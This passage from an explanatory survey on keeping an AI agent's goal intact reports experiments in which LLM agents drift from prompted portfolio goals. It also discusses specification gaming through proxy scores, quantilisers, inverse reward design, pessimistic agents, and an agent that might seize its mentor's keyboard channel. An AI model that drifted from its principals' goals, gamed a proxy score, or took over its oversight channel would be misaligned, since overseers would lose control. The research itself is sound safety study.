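Returning to U requires the agent to keep the original definition, so deleting parts of it to save storage could be a serious mistake. The agent must also be able to compare new versions with it, which is difficult when evaluating the definition takes too much computation. The agent could use less computation by returning to U only at every tenth revision, which keeps the error below 10ε. Armstrong's advice to check each new model against the situations in which the agent first acquired its goal would serve the same purpose.

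### Goal drift in language models

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem in language models that act as agents. They had models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each model's system prompt (its standing instructions) set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. The models read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but nobody instructed them to change their goal.

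The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget a model put into the right shares under this pressure than without it. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told them to ignore the other goal completely, greatly reduced drift in every model.

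In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later. All four drifted more when the profit phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. The models mostly drifted much less, so the length of the record alone didn't explain the drift. When they replaced the models' past replies with random text, drift rose as these examples accumulated. This suggests the models were imitating their own records, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

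Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had these models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters, with its record still in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. When the models took over ten quarters after a 32-quarter period of pursuing the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares.

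A model's own record can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told models to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but also note that the models may favour some values over others. They ran each emergency-room experiment only five times.

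No model in these experiments rewrote its code, its training or its goal. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent would preserve its goal while revising itself, or whether the decline that Tětek and colleagues describe would occur. The goals came from prompts and each choice was between two clear alternatives, so the results may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training.

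In the experiments, the goal was in the prompt at every step, so the models could have consulted it, yet some still followed the record of earlier behaviour. Keeping the original definition is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't act on it. But each takeover involved only one change of model, so the experiments don't show whether errors add up over many changes. Researchers could test this by having each model write the goal for the next and comparing every version with the first.

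## Limiting optimisation when the approximation is in doubt

An agent may have no way to find out where Û is wrong, because its errors are too rare for tests to reveal or because nobody has decided what the goal implies for a new kind of stone. Some researchers conclude that the agent should assume Û is wrong somewhere and choose actions that turn out tolerably well anyway. Some proposals keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour, while others make it wary of situations its designers never had in mind.

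### Choosing at random from the better plans

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a quantiliser. It ranks actions by Û and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, D, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. For example, D could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. If q is 0.01, the agent samples from the top 1% of this distribution. If q is 1, it imitates the person.

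Let c(a) be an action's hidden cost, the amount by which Û overrates it, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Sampling from the top 1% makes the actions there up to 100 times as likely as before and rules out all the others. With Q for the quantiliser's probabilities, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \leq \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

If the person's actions do an average of 0.001 units of hidden harm, the quantiliser's do at most 0.1 on average, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose all the harm comes from one action that does 1,000 units of harm and that the person takes once in a million times. If that action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time and does 1,000 units of harm each time. The quantiliser takes it at most once in 10,000 times, so its average harm is at most 0.1.

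Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets a higher score under the same limit. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it was, the best strategy is to make the highest-scoring actions 100 times as likely, working down from the top until the probabilities add up to 1. *When to use quantilization*, an online essay, points out that agents that maximise a weighted mix of the score and similarity to people still tend to settle on a single action, which may carry all the hidden harm. A penalty on Kullback-Leibler divergence leaves the gap that Kwa and colleagues identified. Making a one-in-a-million action a thousand times as likely adds only about 0.006 to the divergence, whereas a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 can make it at most 100 times as likely.

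Best-of-n sampling, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used, has the same kind of bound. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. They found that true reward rose and then fell, which is therefore indirect evidence that the best q is often neither 1 nor close to 0.

Aouad and colleagues' 2026 theory gives a rough idea of where to stop optimising, though they did not write it for quantilisers. A quantiliser's divergence from D is log(1/q). Their limit on true reward stops rising once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where pM is roughly the number of relevant training comparisons. With 50 relevant comparisons, this happens when q falls below 1/101, or about 0.01.

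### When the bound is not enough

A quantiliser performs somewhat worse than an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan. In the earlier example, where value and error are both normal, plans from the top 1% are worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. The loss is larger when good plans are rare in D. If only one action in a trillion would achieve the goal, q has to be around 10⁻¹² for the agent to have a good chance of picking it. A base cost of 0.001 then allows a hidden cost as high as a billion.

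The bound's usefulness also depends on D. One objection to agents that accept good but imperfect plans is that they might build a maximiser to do the work for them. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would avoid this if D gives building a maximiser a very low probability. That is a reasonable assumption for a D based on miners, but perhaps not for one based on software engineers, who often write optimisation programs.

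Repeated choices weaken the bound quickly. If a disaster requires three actions in a row, and a person independently takes each 1% of the time, the person causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 that makes the three choices separately could cause it every time, if those actions score highest. If the quantiliser instead ranks whole three-step plans and samples once, it causes the disaster at most once in 10,000 attempts, but it can't be as selective at each step.

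*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, assuming that costs are independent. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so quantilising need not be much harder than ordinary optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a method that does not rely on human behaviour. The agent visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. This works well if states with truly high rewards greatly outnumber those with false readings. It may fail for a diamond maximiser that can make any amount of lookalike stone, because states with false readings could then be too common.

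The derivation above assumed that Û never underrates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. If Û can underrate an action by up to b, and D has an average hidden cost of k, the quantiliser's average hidden cost is at most

$$\frac{k + (1-q)\,b}{q}$$

With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and b = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.1 to 1.09, because small hidden benefits in ordinary actions can mask a large hidden cost elsewhere. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes unlimited hidden benefits and costs as the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, because even the demonstrated actions could have complex effects far into the future.

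Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with misleading scores. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far right it was. A hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

The quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at the smallest q, 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one the theory covers. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates these results. The experiments support limiting optimisation but give little reason to prefer quantilising to copying people.

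### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A quantiliser never questions Û. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose an agent that does. It treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want, and interprets it in light of the situations they had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

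$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)]\big)$$

Here w̃ is the stated reward, w is a candidate for the true one, and M̃ is the training environment. ξ is the path an agent would take there if it pursued w̃, and φ(ξ) describes that path's features, such as how much grass it crosses. The expectation measures how good the agent's behaviour would be if w were the true reward. A higher β means the designers are better at choosing w̃. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer w from w̃.

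For example, suppose the diamond maximiser's designers were thinking only of ordinary mines, where stone that passes the assay is diamond. In those mines, the best behaviour is the same whether the goal is "high assay score" or "bonded carbon", and it has the same value under both. That the designers wrote down the assay score is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other, so the agent should keep both as candidates.

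Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer never thought about lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. Any reward value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot could infer that the stated reward didn't show how the designer valued lava.

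In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical readings for each square. The designer gave targets a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, then fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains. Taken literally, this function would give lava an arbitrary value. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than those that took the function literally. All the robots did worse when the designer defined rewards using a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

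These robots also needed a cautious way to use their uncertainty. An agent that averages the candidates plans exactly as if it were certain of their average, although it may still seek information that would help it choose between them, as the agent that listened to the geologist did. Instead of averaging, the robots sampled candidates and planned for the worst of them.

A plan's worst case depends on what the agent measures rewards against. Suppose it scores plans A and B relative to B. B then gets 0 from every candidate, so the agent chooses A only if every candidate scores A higher. Measuring relative to A reverses this, making A the default. In a preliminary comparison, the best results came from measuring against typical behaviour in training, which makes the familiar plan the default.

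Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also fails if no candidate is close to U. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not come from the set of rewards the designer could have written, so the agent can consider richer goals than its designers could express. But if none of its candidates distinguishes diamond from the lookalike, plan B will score best under all of them, and planning for the worst of them won't help.

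### Planning for the worst and admitting uncertainty

Cohen and Hutter (2020) developed a more general form of worst-case planning in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has many models of the world rather than a list of candidate goals, and each model predicts both observations and rewards. Models that have made the same predictions so far can differ on whether a new event would be good or terrible, so they can represent many of the same doubts as candidate goals.

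The agent collects its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest minimum expected reward across those models. Because this discourages it from trying anything new, it sometimes lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose the action.

Consider any event E that has never happened, such as the manufacture of a lookalike stone. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

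$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the probability it initially gives to the true model of the world, μ. The proof uses another model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. c_E is that model's initial probability relative to μ's. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent always considers both, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero. It will do something else or defer to its mentor.

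The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If c_E is one in a million and w(μ) is 0.01, β must exceed 0.9999999999 to guarantee a less than 1% chance that the agent causes E. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor act for a long period first, which would make w(μ) larger in practice. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same caution could stop the agent from being the first to use a safer way of making diamond.

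Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. It can also earn more than the mentor, as in an example where heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, if its rewards come from the assay, it matches its mentor only in assay score. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and no computer could run the agent unless the class of models were very simple. An agent with limited computing power could use the same idea, but the proof would not apply to it.

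Doubt about the goal can also come from a conflict between values. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain strong ethical intuitions at once, because together they imply a cycle, such as A being better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A.

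Any complete ranking violates at least one of these four requirements. If an agent spreads its probability over complete rankings, its probabilities of violating each requirement add up to at least 1, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The agent could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but it would have to leave open at least two of the comparisons in the cycle, because any three settle the fourth. Leaving pairs unranked resembles Field's account of "mass", on which an old goal ranks two options only when its readings agree.

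Eckersley suggests that an agent with an uncertain objective should take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. The agent could also do nothing, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley concedes that none of these options is ideal.

He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The conjecture can't hold for every way of handling uncertainty, since an agent that averages its possible utility functions behaves as if it were certain of the average.

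### Who counts as the people to ask

If an agent's category becomes unclear, for instance because its reward splinters, the agent could ask its designers which reading they prefer. But it could also lose track of what "the designers" refers to, along with what "carbon" refers to. It may also face borderline cases, such as a designer's replacement or a simulation of a designer that answers faster.

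One reply is to give the agent a fixed channel for asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets whoever is at the other end choose its next action, so it doesn't have to identify anyone or rely on a concept of "mentor" that could break when its physics changes. They don't present this as an answer to the regress. The drawback is similar to AIXI's, because the channel isn't tied to any particular person, and a thief who takes over the keyboard becomes the mentor. The agent might also try to take control of the keyboard itself, although a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid being the first to do so.

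Another reply is that the agent needs only one clear example of a designer, so it can leave the borderline cases unsettled. But a maximiser may seek out borderline designers, just as it seeks out borderline diamonds, to find whoever is most likely to approve plan B. The agent would have to limit its optimisation here too, for example by consulting the people it has usually consulted.

The agent could also ask people before it changes ontology, while its old concept of a person still works. It could keep the old model running alongside the new one until people have confirmed which parts of the new model correspond to them. This takes extra memory, and the agent has to notice the change in time. Together these measures make the regress much less likely to cause trouble, but they don't guarantee that "designer" will keep its referent.

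The right people can also give bad answers. Eckersley points out that people often miss important ethical principles and may not question software that advises them. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if we would trust the mentor never to take it. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of asking the mentor to approve the agent's plans.

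### Plan A or plan B

Suppose plan A is the usual way of mining, and plan B is a new process. A scores 9 and produces 10 tonnes of diamond. B scores 12 and, as before, produces 12 tonnes if its stone is real and 2 if most of it is the lookalike. People would choose B one time in 1,000. Asking an expert gives the right answer but takes time worth 0.5 tonnes of diamond.

| Method | Choice | Tonnes if B's stone is real | Tonnes if B is mostly lookalike | What happens to the goal |
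|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the assay score | B | 12 | 2 | The score replaces it |
| Quantilise with q = 0.01 | A 90% of the time, B 10% | 10.2 | 9.2 | Limits the damage only |
| Inverse reward design, worst case | A | 10 | 10 | Stays open to correction |
| Pessimism about world-models | A | 10 | 10 | Limits the damage only |
| Uncertain objective, then ask | Whichever is better | 11.5 | 9.5 | Stays faithful if the answer is right |

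The worst-case methods give up 2 tonnes if B's stone is real, and the quantiliser gives up 1.8. The table assumes that the agent using inverse reward design has "bonded carbon" among its candidates and measures rewards relative to A, and that the pessimistic agent has a model in which B goes badly. The quantiliser needs no hypothesis about what might be wrong with B, but it relies on people rarely choosing B.

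The methods also respond differently to correction. If the designers explain that they wanted bonded carbon, the agent using inverse reward design can update its probabilities and pursue that goal. A quantiliser whose Û is still the assay score keeps ranking B above A. The pessimistic agent's goal is still its reward, so new information changes its plans only by changing the rewards it expects.

Asking the expert gives the highest average yield in this example if the chance of a lookalike is between about 6% and 75%. But if the expert relies on the same assay as the agent, the expert will approve B whether or not the stone is mostly lookalike. When it is, the agent gets 1.5 tonnes, less than it would have got by maximising the assay score without asking.
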